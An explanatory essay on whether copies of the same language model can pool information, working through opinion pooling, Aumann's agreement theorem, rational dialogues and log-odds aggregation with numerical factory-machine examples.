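# Can copies of the same AI model pool information when they share a prior?

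## What would it mean for copies of a model to pool information?

Pooling information means combining what several agents know into a single judgement. Statisticians and philosophers have long studied how to do this, usually with human experts in mind. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) begins with a panel of climate scientists who must deliver one report and a jury that must settle the facts of a case. The problem now also arises for artificial intelligence, because a company can run many copies of the same language model at once. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text how to continue a text, and so how to answer questions. Developers have the copies vote, argue with one another, or divide a job between them. Unlike the scientists on a panel, the copies all had the same training and so begin with the same expectations about the world.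 Economists and philosophers have proved strong results about agents who begin that way.

### Copies, contexts and chance

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in a 2024 statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same file, which never changes. A copy is one running instance of such a model.

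The instance is the useful unit for questions about pooling, since one instance can have evidence that another lacks. There are other ways to count. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine an assistant that spawns seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen, each with its own tasks and memory. *The Artificial Self* lists the instance, the model and the persona among the coherent places to draw the boundary.

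That evidence is in the copy's context, which is everything the copy can refer to when it answers, including instructions, documents, tool results, and messages from other copies. Anthropic describes the context window, which holds this material, as a "working memory", distinct from the text on which the model trained. If one copy's context holds a machine's maintenance log and another's holds the same machine's sensor readings, the copies have different information even though their weights are identical.

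Even with identical contexts, two copies can answer differently. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program then picks one by weighted random choice, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likelier tokens; at zero the program should, in theory, always pick the likeliest. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates this deliberate randomness from a second kind, which comes from the system that runs the model and persists at temperature zero. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) notes that repeated calls may produce different results even under settings meant to prevent it. So when two copies disagree, they may have different information because they read different things, or the disagreement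 may be due to chance alone.

### Prior, evidence and posterior

Suppose that one machine in five of a certain make has a fault. Someone who knows this and nothing else about a particular machine should give it a 20% probability of being faulty. That is the prior, the probability before any observation of the case at hand. The posterior is the probability after taking the evidence into account, and Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim with probability p are p divided by (1 − p), so 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, or 1/4. Then

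posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Take a test that flags 80% of faulty machines and, wrongly, 20% of sound ones. Its likelihood ratio is 80/20 = 4. A flag therefore turns odds of 1/4 into odds of 1, which is a probability of 50%.

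A second piece of evidence multiplies the odds again if it is independent of the first. Here, independent means that among faulty machines, the result of one test doesn't help predict the result of the other, and the same is true among sound machines. People often use the logarithm of the odds because it turns multiplication into addition. In base 2, the log odds for the 20% prior are −2, and each independent flag adds 2.

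Agents have a shared prior, or common prior, if they all have the same probability distribution before any of them observes anything. Copies of one model seem to be an example, though how well a language model fits the definition is a separate question. A private observation is one that only one agent has.

The last idea the theorems need is common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) introduces it with a class of students who each know that the instructor will be late, but think that nobody else knows. Once a student says so aloud, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. These extra layers can change what people do, as a puzzle in the same article shows. Diners at a barbecue can see sauce on other people's faces but not on their own. Suppose two of them are messy. Each can see the other, so both already know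 that somebody is messy. The cook then announces that at least one person is messy, and that a bell will keep ringing until everyone who is messy has wiped their face. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped their own at the first ring, so both wipe their faces at the second.

The diners learned nothing new about anybody's face from the cook's announcement itself, but it let each of them learn something from the other's inaction. An agent that hears another's posterior, and knows the prior behind it, can likewise infer something about what the other has observed. Robert Aumann built on this idea in his 1976 agreement theorem, which proves that agents with a common prior must have the same posterior if their posteriors are common knowledge.

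### Three things that go by the name of pooling

In the simplest sense, pooling means combining different observations of the world. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a patient whose chart suggests a heart attack. Every agent reads the chart, and three of them each also have a result from a tool that no other agent has used. No agent could have worked out these results from the chart alone. They include a normal level of troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) and unequal blood pressure in the two arms. Together, the results point instead to an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery.

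Agents can also combine different pieces of reasoning about the same observation. For example, two copies might try to work out whether 8,051 is prime. One tries small divisors, finds none that work, and answers that it is probably prime. The other notices that 8,051 is 90² − 7², and therefore 83 × 97. The first copy gains from reading the second's answer, but a reasoner with unlimited time could have worked it out from the question alone.

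Finally, averaging can reduce the randomness of sampling. If the same copy is run repeatedly on the same test result and puts the probability of a fault at 40%, then 60%, then 50%, the mean of many runs will be steadier than any single run. But the mean only estimates what the model tends to answer, so if the model tends to answer badly, the mean will be bad too. Self-consistency reduces this randomness for answers that are not numbers, by sampling many answers to one prompt and returning the most frequent.

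Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves a result that distinguishes observations from the other two. If the agents' individual evidence adds nothing about the answer beyond what their common context already contains, then exchanging messages can't add anything either. The result concerns what an ideal reader could extract from the messages. Real models have limited computation, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that they can improve through extra computation on the same context, including by conversing.

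In practice, the three tend to occur together. A team of K agents that talks for T rounds makes roughly K × T calls to the model where a single agent makes one, so it gets more samples and more reasoning whether or not the agents exchange any evidence. A team outscoring a single answer therefore doesn't by itself show that information passed between the copies.

### Same context or different contexts

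How to treat the copies' answers depends on whether the copies have seen the same information. Dietrich (2004) opens *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information* with a group whose members all give a hypothesis a probability of 70%, and asks whether the group should also say 70% or something higher. 70% is reasonable if all the members have identical information, but if each reached it on separate evidence, the right figure may be much higher or much lower.

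Dietrich and List describe two opposite cases. Under informational symmetry, everyone's probabilities rest on the same information. Under informational asymmetry, people share a fixed background, but each also has private information that doesn't overlap with anyone else's. In their example, every expert on a panel gives an event a probability of 0.9. In the symmetric case, the panel should also say 0.9. In the asymmetric case, if each expert reached 0.9 from a much lower prior using private evidence, the panel should go above 0.9, because the group has more information than any one member.

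Copies of a model can be given the same context or different contexts, just as people can have the same information or different information. The case of shared information fits copies even better than it fits people. Dietrich and List allow people with the same information to disagree because they interpret it differently, but copies with the same weights and the same context can disagree only by chance.

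Both cases are common. A developer who sends one prompt to a model forty times has forty copies with the same context. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes instances with separate contexts, where one might research market trends in Asia while another researches Europe. Many systems fall in between. For example, copies may start from the same instructions but run their own searches and find some of the same pages. A team can also move from one case to the other. Once every copy has read everything the others found, they all have the same evidence and no private information left to pool.

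### The test of success

Agreement is a poor test of whether copies have pooled what they know, since they can all agree on a mistake. A better standard is the full-information answer, which is what one agent would answer if it had every agent's observations. Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, scores groups of language-model agents against this standard. In one task, six agents plan staffing levels, each using its own facts. Two of the facts describe the same contract in different units, so an agent that adds everything up will count that contract twice. In 37 of the 240 runs in which agents exchanged only their numerical estimates, the group agreed on an inaccurate answer. In 72 of the 240 runs in which agents also explained their estimates, the group's median was accurate even though its members still disagreed.

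The full-information answer can serve as a ceiling on how well a team of copies can do. Agents write their messages from what is in their contexts, and *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies a standard theorem of information theory to conclude that these messages cannot carry more information about the correct answer than the contexts do. An ideal reasoner with access to all the contexts can therefore do at least as well as a team that passes summaries around. An actual copy may handle a very long context badly, and Anthropic gives this as one reason to split up work, since a separate copy can read an order history of more than 2,000 tokens and pass on the 50 to 100 that matter. A team of copies might therefore do better than one actual copy that holds everything, but not better than an ideal reasoner with the same evidence.

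### Two reports of 50%

The example of the faulty machine shows how much the difference between the two cases matters. Two copies of a model start from the prior of 20%. Each reads a test result that quadruples the odds of a fault, and each reports a probability of 50%. What should someone who receives both reports believe?

It helps to count. Out of 1,000 machines, 200 are faulty and 800 are sound.

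| What the copies have seen between them | Faulty machines that fit | Sound machines that fit | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One flag, which both copies read | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Two flags from independent tests, one for each copy | 128 | 32 | 80% |

If both copies read the same test, the second report adds no information and the full-information answer is 50%. If they read independent tests, the odds go from 1/4 to 1 and then to 4, so the full-information answer is 80%, higher than either copy's own figure. One in five machines with two flags is still sound. In both cases, neither copy has made an error and the reports are word for word the same.

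No formula that uses only the two reports can give the right answer in both situations. Averaging gives 50% in both, which is far too low when the tests are independent. Treating every report as new evidence gives 80% in both, which counts a shared test twice. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) make the same point for a range of rules in *Every pooling rule has its world*. Given reports of 0.3 and 0.8, the formulas they consider return values from 0.55 to 0.86, and the correct one depends on what the numbers represent and how the sources are related.

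The joint answer also depends on the shared prior. Dietrich tabulates it for two agents with independent evidence who both report 50%. If their prior was 10%, the joint answer is 90%, and if their prior was 25%, it is 75%. If the prior was already 50%, the joint answer stays at 50%, because neither agent's evidence pointed either way. If the prior was 75%, the joint answer is 25%, because both agents must have seen evidence against the claim.

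Someone who can't find out which tests the copies read has to allow for both the possibility that they read the same test and the possibility that they read different ones. If the two are equally likely, the probability that this machine is faulty is 60%, because one would expect 144 faulty and 96 sound machines out of the 1,000 to produce this pair of reports. No better estimate is possible from the two reported numbers and the prior alone. If each copy also named the test it had read, it would be clear whether they had read the same one.

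## Why can agents with the same prior not agree to disagree?

Under Aumann's agreement theorem, two agents who share a prior must have equal posteriors once those posteriors are common knowledge, even if neither agent knows what the other has seen. Aumann (1976) published the result in *Agreeing to Disagree* "with some diffidence", because the mathematics is trivial once the definitions are in place.

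### States, cells and common knowledge

Suppose a factory has nine machines, numbered 1 to 9. Everyone knows that machines 3 and 4 are faulty and that the others are sound. Someone picks a machine at random, and the question is whether it is faulty. There are nine possible states of the world, one for each machine that could be picked, and the shared prior gives each a probability of 1/9. An event is a set of states. The event that the picked machine is faulty is {3, 4}, so its prior probability is 2/9.

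Alice learns which room the machine stands in, and Bob learns which company made it. Both of them know the floor plan and the list of makers:

- Alice's rooms: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9}
- Bob's makers: {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8}, {9}

Each list is a partition, meaning it divides all the states into cells that don't overlap. An agent learns from its private observation only which of its own cells contains the true state. Its posterior for an event is the share of that cell's prior probability that falls inside the event. Suppose machine 1 is picked. Alice knows only that the machine is 1, 2 or 3, one of which is faulty, so she assigns a probability of 1/3 to a fault. Bob knows only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, two of which are faulty, so he assigns 1/2.

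Formally, an event is common knowledge if it holds in every state in a set C. To build C, we start with the true state and add every state that Alice can't tell apart from it. We then add every state that Bob can't tell apart from any of those, do the same for Alice again, and continue until the set stops growing. Each round corresponds to one more layer of "Alice knows that Bob knows", which is how Aumann shows that this definition matches the informal one.

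In the factory, the set grows to include all nine machines. Starting from machine 1, Alice's room adds 2 and 3, and Bob's maker adds 4. Machine 4 shares a room with 5 and 6, which share a maker with 7 and 8, which share a room with 9. Alice's posterior is 1/3 for some of these machines and 0 for others, while Bob's is 1/2 for some and 0 for others. Neither posterior is common knowledge, so the two don't have to be equal.

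Yet Alice and Bob do know each other's posteriors. Machines 1, 2 and 3 all have the same maker, so Alice can work out that Bob is at 1/2. Bob can work out that Alice is at 1/3, because she would be at 1/3 in either of the rooms he considers possible. But Bob doesn't know whether Alice knows his figure, because the pick could be machine 4, in which case she would be unsure whether he was at 1/2 or at 0. Aumann gives a four-state example with the same gap in knowledge to show that the theorem fails when people merely know each other's posteriors.

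### Why the posteriors must be equal

Let Alice and Bob have the same prior p, and let A be an event. By the theorem, if it is common knowledge at the true state that Alice's posterior for A is a and Bob's is b, then a = b.

A school illustrates the reason. If 40% of the pupils in every class wear glasses, then 40% of the pupils in the school do. If each pupil also belongs to exactly one club, it can't be true that 60% of the pupils in every club wear glasses, because then 60% of the school would.

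In the proof, the set C plays the part of the school. It consists of whole cells of Alice's partition, since whenever C contains a state it also contains every state that Alice can't tell apart from it. Her posterior is common knowledge, so it is a in every one of those cells. For each such cell D, then,

p(A and D) = a × p(D).

Adding these up over all of Alice's cells in C gives

p(A and C) = a × p(C).

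C also consists of whole cells of Bob's partition, and his posterior is b in each, so the same sum gives p(A and C) = b × p(C), and so a = b.

Leifer and Duarte (2022), in *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, give the argument for any number of agents and state that their common posterior is p(A given C), the probability of the event given only what is common knowledge. The same averaging works for ranges. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) shows that if it is common knowledge that each of two agents' posteriors lies within a certain range, the two ranges must overlap. So even if the agents round their figures, they can't have common knowledge that one posterior is between 60% and 70% and the other is between 20% and 30%.

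### How a conversation reaches agreement

Aumann's theorem does not explain how the posteriors become common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) describes a process in which two agents take turns announcing their posteriors, and each revises after hearing the other's. If the partitions are finite, the agents reach a common posterior after finitely many steps. John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis were students of the economist Kenneth Arrow in the summer of 1977, and they recall in *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) that neither they nor Arrow could believe Aumann's paper.

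After each announcement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number. When the pick is machine 1, the conversation in the factory goes as follows.

| Announcement | States it rules out | What the speaker would have announced there | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5, 6 | 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Alice: 1/3 | 4 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
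| Bob: 1/3 | none | | 1 to 3 |

Alice's opening estimate of 1/3 rules out the third room, which has no faulty machines, but not the first or second, which each have one faulty machine out of three. Bob's estimate of 1/2 then rules out machines 5 and 6. If the machine were either of those, he would have known it came from the second maker, whose machines are all sound, and he would have said 0.

Alice now repeats 1/3. If the pick had been machine 4, she would have started with 4, 5 and 6 as possibilities, and Bob's 1/2 would have ruled out 5 and 6, so she would have announced a probability of 1. Because she doesn't, Bob can rule out machine 4, which leaves 1, 2 and 3. He moves to 1/3 and they agree. Both posteriors are now constant over the remaining states, so they are common knowledge, as the theorem requires.

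The first two announcements gave Alice and Bob no new information about the machine, since Bob already knew that Alice was at 1/3 and Alice already knew that Bob was at 1/2. Like the cook's announcement to the messy diners, they mattered because they made public what each side knew separately. After that, the fact that Alice kept her estimate became evidence. The two agents don't reach agreement by compromising, since Alice never changes her estimate and the final figure is well below 5/12, the midpoint between their starting estimates.

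Such conversations eventually end in agreement. A finite list of states can't keep shrinking, so at some point both agents must speak in turn without ruling any out. If an announcement rules out nothing, the speaker would have made it in every remaining state. Once that holds for both agents, both posteriors are common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

The agents' announcements can look very odd before they agree. For any number n, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis construct a case in which the two agents each repeat their own conflicting figure for n − 1 steps and agree at step n. In 2023 they proved more generally that any finite sequence of announcements can be the start of a perfectly rational dialogue, given some set of states, prior and pair of partitions. The only restriction is that once someone announces 0 or 1, every later announcement must be the same. In one of their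 examples, two agents announce 1/4 four times between them, and then both announce 3/4. Someone who sees only the announced numbers therefore can't tell whether the agents are reasoning well.

A stated probability can also be hard to interpret because it doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where all biases are equally likely at the start. After seeing one toss, an observer should give heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss if the first was heads, and 1/3 if it was tails. Suppose Alice has seen one head and Bob one tail. If each knows that the other has seen one toss, each can infer the other's toss from the announced probability, and both move to 1/2. But Alice would also announce 2/3 if she had seen three heads and one tail, and then Bob should move to 4/7. If he doesn't know how many tosses she saw, he has to weigh the possibilities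 using their shared prior over that number. Her next announcement may help him narrow them down.

### How much communication agreement takes

A finite conversation might still be absurdly long. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected this to be one reason why honest, rational people disagree, but Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, found that fairly few messages are enough if the agents accept approximate agreement. Say that they want their estimates to be within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If they take turns to announce their current estimates, they need at most

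1 / (δε²)

messages. To get within 1/4 of each other with probability 3/4, for example, they need at most 64. The number of messages doesn't depend on how much the agents know.

Agents with the same prior cannot agree to disagree because Bob's next estimate, averaged over all the states in which Alice would have announced the number she did, must equal her number. Aaronson credits this fact to the economist Robin Hanson. In the factory, Alice's first announcement of 1/3 leaves machines 1 to 6 as possibilities. Bob would reply 1/2 for four of them and 0 for the other two, which averages to 1/3.

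An eavesdropper who has heard only Alice's announcement should expect Bob's reply to match her figure on average. Aaronson concludes that Alice herself should expect this too, but she needn't, because she also has her private observation. When the pick is machine 1, she announces 1/3 knowing that Bob will reply 1/2. The bound on the number of messages requires only the claim about the eavesdropper.

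The bound comes from the square of the latest estimate, averaged over all the states and weighted by the prior. Each new message raises this average by the mean squared gap between the speaker's estimate and the listener's new one. As long as there is at least a δ chance that the gap is larger than ε, the rise is more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average cannot exceed 1 and can rise by this much at most 1/(δε²) times. In the factory, the average is 2/27 after Alice's first announcement, 3/27 after Bob's and 4/27 after her second. It then stops rising because no state has a gap left.

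An exact probability could take many digits to write down, so Aaronson also considers two-bit messages. He imagines a third person, Charlie, who has the same prior and hears every message but has no private evidence. Alice and Bob can both work out Charlie's estimate, so each only needs to report whether their own estimate is well above it, well below it, or close to it. The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), though with a much larger constant. For a fixed δ, the total is therefore of order 1/ε² bits.

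The result extends to groups of N agents who pass messages along a network. The number of messages is then of order Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of links a message must cross between two agents. If every agent communicates only with a central coordinator, d is 2, and the number of messages grows in proportion to N.

Agents can sometimes reach agreement faster by sharing evidence than by announcing their estimates. Aaronson constructs a case in which announcing estimates takes almost 1/ε² messages, because each announcement resolves one disagreement but creates another. In the same case, two short messages are enough if the agents instead send a few pieces of their underlying evidence, adding more random noise to each successive piece.

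Computation is a harder constraint than communication. If it takes n bits to describe a state of the world, there are 2ⁿ states, and an exact Bayesian would need a probability for each, which is infeasible when n is 10,000. Aaronson instead has each agent estimate probabilities by sampling states consistent with what it has seen. When an estimate is close to a boundary between messages, a small sampling error could make the agent send the wrong one, so the agents add noise to their messages to blur the boundaries. They can then imitate ideal Bayesians so well that a referee with unlimited computing power, who sees all their evidence and the whole transcript, could hardly tell the difference.

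The time this procedure takes doesn't grow exponentially with n, so limited agents have reason to think that agreement needn't, in principle, become harder as they learn more. But the time does grow exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). For an ε of 0.1, 1/ε⁶ alone is a million, and Aaronson accepts that the procedure isn't practical.

### Which assumptions the proof uses

In 2026 the Harvard economist Scott Kominers and a group from the start-up Axiom Math translated Aumann's theorem into Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The files in Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* include proofs by the company's AI system, AxiomProver, and a version of the main proof that people tidied. They accompany a paper on "assumption accounting", which means listing everything a proof relies on.

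Aumann's paper contains a complete proof of the theorem, which is the averaging argument above. *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years* (Lichtenberg, 2026) overstates Axiom's result by reporting that nobody had proved the theorem before. Kominers made the narrower claim to Lichtenberg that the proof relied implicitly on more than people had realised.

Aumann acknowledged in 1976 that his theorem assumes Alice and Bob know each other's partitions, since otherwise they couldn't interpret each other's posteriors. He argued that this adds no restriction, because a full description of a state of the world already includes how each person gets information in that state. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015), identifies four assumptions that Aumann's short statement of the theorem leaves out. It must be common knowledge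 which prior the agents share, that each updates it by conditioning on the evidence, that an agent who knows something knows that they know it, and that agents update only on things that are true. Lederman shows that if any one of these assumptions is weakened in natural ways, people with a common prior can agree to disagree.

In the factory example, Bob rules out machine 4 because he is sure what Alice would have announced if it had been the pick. If he thought she might have misread the room number, or drawn the wrong conclusion from his announcement of 1/2, her second announcement of 1/3 would be much weaker evidence.

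The proof requires less than a fully shared prior. After *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* mentioned the Lean proof, Aaronson remarked to a reader that economists have always known that the theorem needs a common prior. The reader, Michael Frank Martin, replied that the agents only have to give the event the same probability conditional on C, the set of states that defines common knowledge. The averaging argument supports this. With separate priors, Alice's posterior must equal her own probability for A given C, and Bob's must equal his. If those two probabilities match, the posteriors match, however much the priors differ elsewhere.

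That does weaken the theorem's assumption, but it helps less with the conversation, because Bob can learn from Alice's announcements only if he knows what she would have announced in states other than the true one. Those announcements depend on her prior over those states too. A common prior that everyone knows to be common is the simplest way to give him that knowledge.

The agents also don't have to follow Bayes' rule exactly. Leifer and Duarte show that the theorem holds for any updating rule under which posteriors average back to the prior, whatever the partition. One such rule moves an agent only part of the way from the prior to the Bayesian posterior, which might suit an agent that thinks it sometimes hallucinates evidence. Two agents who both use this rule, and move the same fraction of the way, still can't agree to disagree.

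*Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* proves that large disagreements remain impossible when common knowledge is only approximate. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet had earlier replaced certainty at every layer with a probability of at least p. They found a bound on the difference between the posteriors, and this bound shrinks to zero as p approaches 1. Axiom Math's files also include a version of this result.

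Most of the argument about people has been over the assumption that they share a prior. The economist John Harsanyi held that rational people who have always had the same information have no basis for different probabilities. Aumann remarked that the theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree, but noted that they may also suspect each other of systematic errors. Aaronson extends Harsanyi's argument to the origin of priors. If different teachers or careers gave two people different priors, they had the same prior before those influences, so their disagreement comes from different experiences. Tracing priors back this way ends somewhere around the genes for people and at a single set of weights for copies of one model, though sharing weights doesn't settle whether the model behaves like an agent with a prior.

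### Agreement without truth

The theorem relates the agents' posteriors to each other, and to the world only through the prior. Suppose that Alice and Bob are wrong about the factory, and that machine 1 is faulty while machines 3 and 4 are sound. Neither doubts the list of faulty machines, so their shared mistake doesn't slow their agreement. They make the same four announcements and settle on 1/3, even though the machine in question is certain to be faulty.

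This is also part of why agreement takes so little communication. Aaronson measures only how long agents take to agree with each other, not whether their estimates match reality. Two agents who ignored their evidence and always announced 1/2 would agree before exchanging a single message. The guarantee that conversations will probably be short also relies on probabilities from the agents' own prior. If that prior is wrong, the true state may be one they considered extremely unlikely, and Aaronson finds it difficult to prove anything about such cases.

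Agents can also agree without having used everything they know, because the value they agree on reflects only what is common knowledge. In the factory, sharing their evidence wouldn't change the answer, because an agent who knew both the room and the maker would still be left with machines 1, 2 and 3, and so with 1/3. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that agents who exchange only posteriors can settle on a different number from the one they would have reached by showing each other their evidence.

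## When does agreement contain everything the agents know?

Alice and Bob each toss a fair coin where the other can't see it, and the question is whether the two coins match. Seeing her own coin doesn't help Alice answer, because Bob's is equally likely to match it or not. She and Bob therefore both give a match a probability of 1/2. They agree before either of them speaks, and their agreement is common knowledge. But if Alice told Bob how her coin landed, he would know whether the coins match.

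Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) call this a false consensus in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*. Exchanging more probabilities can't end it. An announcement helps a listener by ruling out states in which the speaker would have announced something else, but Alice would announce 1/2 in all four states, so her announcement rules out none of them.

If the agents state exact probabilities, a small change to the prior is usually enough to remove this failure. Suppose each coin lands heads 51% of the time. Alice then announces a 51% chance of a match if she has heads and a 49% chance if she has tails, so Bob can tell how her coin landed. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that cases like the fair coins are rare in this sense. But if Alice rounded to the nearest 10%, she would say 50% either way, and Bob would learn nothing.

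### Counting the prior once

At the other extreme, a single exchange pools everything when the agents' observations are independent given the truth, like the separate tests on the faulty machine. The two coins don't meet this condition because, although they are independent of each other, someone who knows that they match can infer one from the other.

When the condition holds, there is a simple formula for the full-information answer. Let L₀ be the log-odds of a claim under the shared prior, and let eᵢ be the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of agent i's observation. By Bayes' rule, agent i's log-odds are

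Lᵢ = L₀ + eᵢ.

An agent with all n observations would start from the same prior and add every eᵢ, because independent evidence adds to log-odds:

L = L₀ + e₁ + … + eₙ.

Since eᵢ = Lᵢ − L₀, this is the same as

L = L₁ + … + Lₙ − (n − 1)L₀.

Each of the n reports includes the prior, but the combined answer should include it only once, so we have to remove n − 1 copies of it. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (2018) calls this rule well known and cites a 1982 paper by Bordley. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024) derives it for two agents in terms of probabilities. If the prior is μ and the reports are x and y, the combined odds are xy/μ to (1 − x)(1 − y)/(1 − μ).

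For the faulty machine, the prior is −2 in base-2 log-odds and a flag adds 2, so an agent who has seen one flag is at 0, or 50%. If a third agent, Carol, joins Alice and Bob, and each has a flag from an independent test, their three reports sum to 0. Subtracting the prior twice gives 0 − 2 × (−2) = 4, or odds of 16 to 1, which is 94%. Counting machines gives the same result, since out of 1,000, about 102 faulty ones and 6 sound ones would get three flags.

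If Carol's test had come back clear, it would have divided the odds by 4, and she would have reported 6%, or −4 in log-odds. The pooled log-odds would then be 0 + 0 − 4 + 4 = 0, or 50%, because her clear result cancels one of the flags.

Anyone who knows the prior can work out the likelihood ratio behind another agent's posterior. When the agents' observations are independent given the truth, these ratios are enough to pool their information, so no agent needs to know which tests the others ran.

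Kong and Schoenebeck use this to show that agents who speak in turn need only one round. Alice says 50%. Bob multiplies her odds by his likelihood ratio and says 80%. Carol does the same with Bob's odds and says 94%, and Alice and Bob then adopt her figure. The formula applies only to reports that the agents make before hearing each other. Applying it to 50%, 80% and 94% would give 99.9%, which is too high because Carol's figure already includes Alice's and Bob's evidence.

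The observations must also be independent given the claim itself, not just given something that affects how likely the claim is. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) point out in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* that weather forecasters study the state of the atmosphere, which only partly determines whether it will rain. Suppose that half of all days are unsettled, with a 70% chance of rain, and the rest are settled, with a 30% chance. Two forecasters have independent evidence that each favours an unsettled day by 4 to 1, so each gives rain a probability of 62%. Together, their evidence favours an unsettled day by 16 to 1, which makes the chance of rain 68%. The formula gives 73%, which is higher than the 70% chance on a day known to be unsettled.

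### Why averages stay too close to the prior

The average of the agents' log-odds is

L₀ + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n,

so it moves only 1/n as far from the prior as the full-information answer does. Averaging probabilities has a similar effect.

Adding the log-odds without the correction gives

nL₀ + e₁ + … + eₙ,

which includes all the evidence but counts the prior n times. The result may be too low or too high, depending on whether the prior is below or above 50%.

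| Shared prior | Independent reports | Average | Log-odds added | Prior counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Three of 50% | 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 20% | Three of 30% | 30% | 7% | 56% |
| 50% | Three of 70% | 70% | 93% | 93% |
| 80% | Two of 8/9 | 89% | 98.5% | 94% |

In the last row, counting the prior twice gives 98.5% instead of 94%. The second row is the most surprising, because three agents who each think a fault is unlikely together have enough evidence to make one more likely than not. Each has seen something that raised the probability from 20% to 30%. Adding their log-odds gives 7% because it counts the 20% prior three times.

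Forecasters often push an average of several probability forecasts towards 0 or 1, which is known as extremising. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) cites several empirical studies in which this improved the forecasts. One explanation it mentions is that each forecaster should allow for useful information that only the others have. Everyone therefore gives a cautious forecast, and averaging doesn't correct for this, even though the group has more information than any of its members.

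Extremising should move the average away from the prior. That usually means towards 0 or 1 if the prior is near 50%, but not in general. With three reports of 30%, pushing the average towards the nearer extreme would lower it, but the right answer is 56%. In Neyman and Roughgarden's example, the US economy has historically grown by 3% a year, and three models predict growth of 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The average is 1.3%, and an extremised forecast would be lower still.

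They also calculate how much extremising can help when little is known about how the experts' information is related. The full-information answer has a lower expected squared error than the prior alone, and they score each method by the share of that improvement it guarantees. They assume that the experts' information has diminishing returns, in a sense they define. With five experts, trusting one at random guarantees 20% of the improvement, averaging guarantees 34%, and averaging and then extremising by a fixed factor guarantees 41%.

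No fixed factor for extremising the average is right in every case. The right amount ranges from none when the experts all have the same evidence to a lot when their evidence is independent.

Someone who doesn't know the prior can still forecast fairly well from the reports of two agents with independent evidence. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2017) uses the average of the two reports as a guess at the prior. According to Chen and colleagues, this method's expected squared error is never more than 0.026 above that of a forecaster who knows everything. But if there is no limit on how the agents' evidence could be related, no method can guarantee an excess error below 0.25, which is what always answering 1/2 guarantees. This is because in the two-coin example the reports are always 1/2, so nobody can improve on that answer even if they know the prior, while someone who saw both coins would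 make no errors.

### When agents share evidence as well as a prior

Suppose three copies of a model all read the same test result, which flags the machine, and then each runs its own independent test, which also flags it. Each copy has seen two flags and reports 80%, or 2 in log-odds. Together they have seen four separate flags, so the full-information log-odds are −2 + 4 × 2 = 6, or 64 to 1.

Subtracting the original prior twice gives 6 + 4 = 10, or odds of 1,024 to 1, which is too high because it counts the shared flag three times. The chance that the machine is sound would appear to be 1 in 1,025 when it is really 1 in 65. The right number to subtract is the log-odds after the shared test, which is 0. When pooling, evidence that every agent has seen therefore belongs with the prior. If copies all read the same briefing, the starting point is what the model would believe after reading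 it.

Partial overlap is harder. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* models experts who each see some of the available evidence, like weather services that share some instruments. Suppose Alice has read tests 1 and 2, Bob has read tests 2 and 3, and all three tests flagged the machine. Each reports 80%. Adding their log-odds and subtracting the log-odds after test 2 alone gives 4, or 94%, the correct answer for three flags. But an outsider who hears only the two reports can't tell how much the evidence overlaps. If Alice and Bob had read the same two tests, the answer would be 80%, and if they had read four different tests between them, 98.5%.

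Agents can also have correlated evidence without having read any of the same tests, for example if their instruments have the same design flaw. *Tell Me Why* (2025) gives a formula for the case where each agent's contribution to the log-odds follows a bell curve and every pair of contributions has the same correlation ρ, given the truth. The full-information answer then adds up the contributions of all n agents and multiplies the total by

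1 / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

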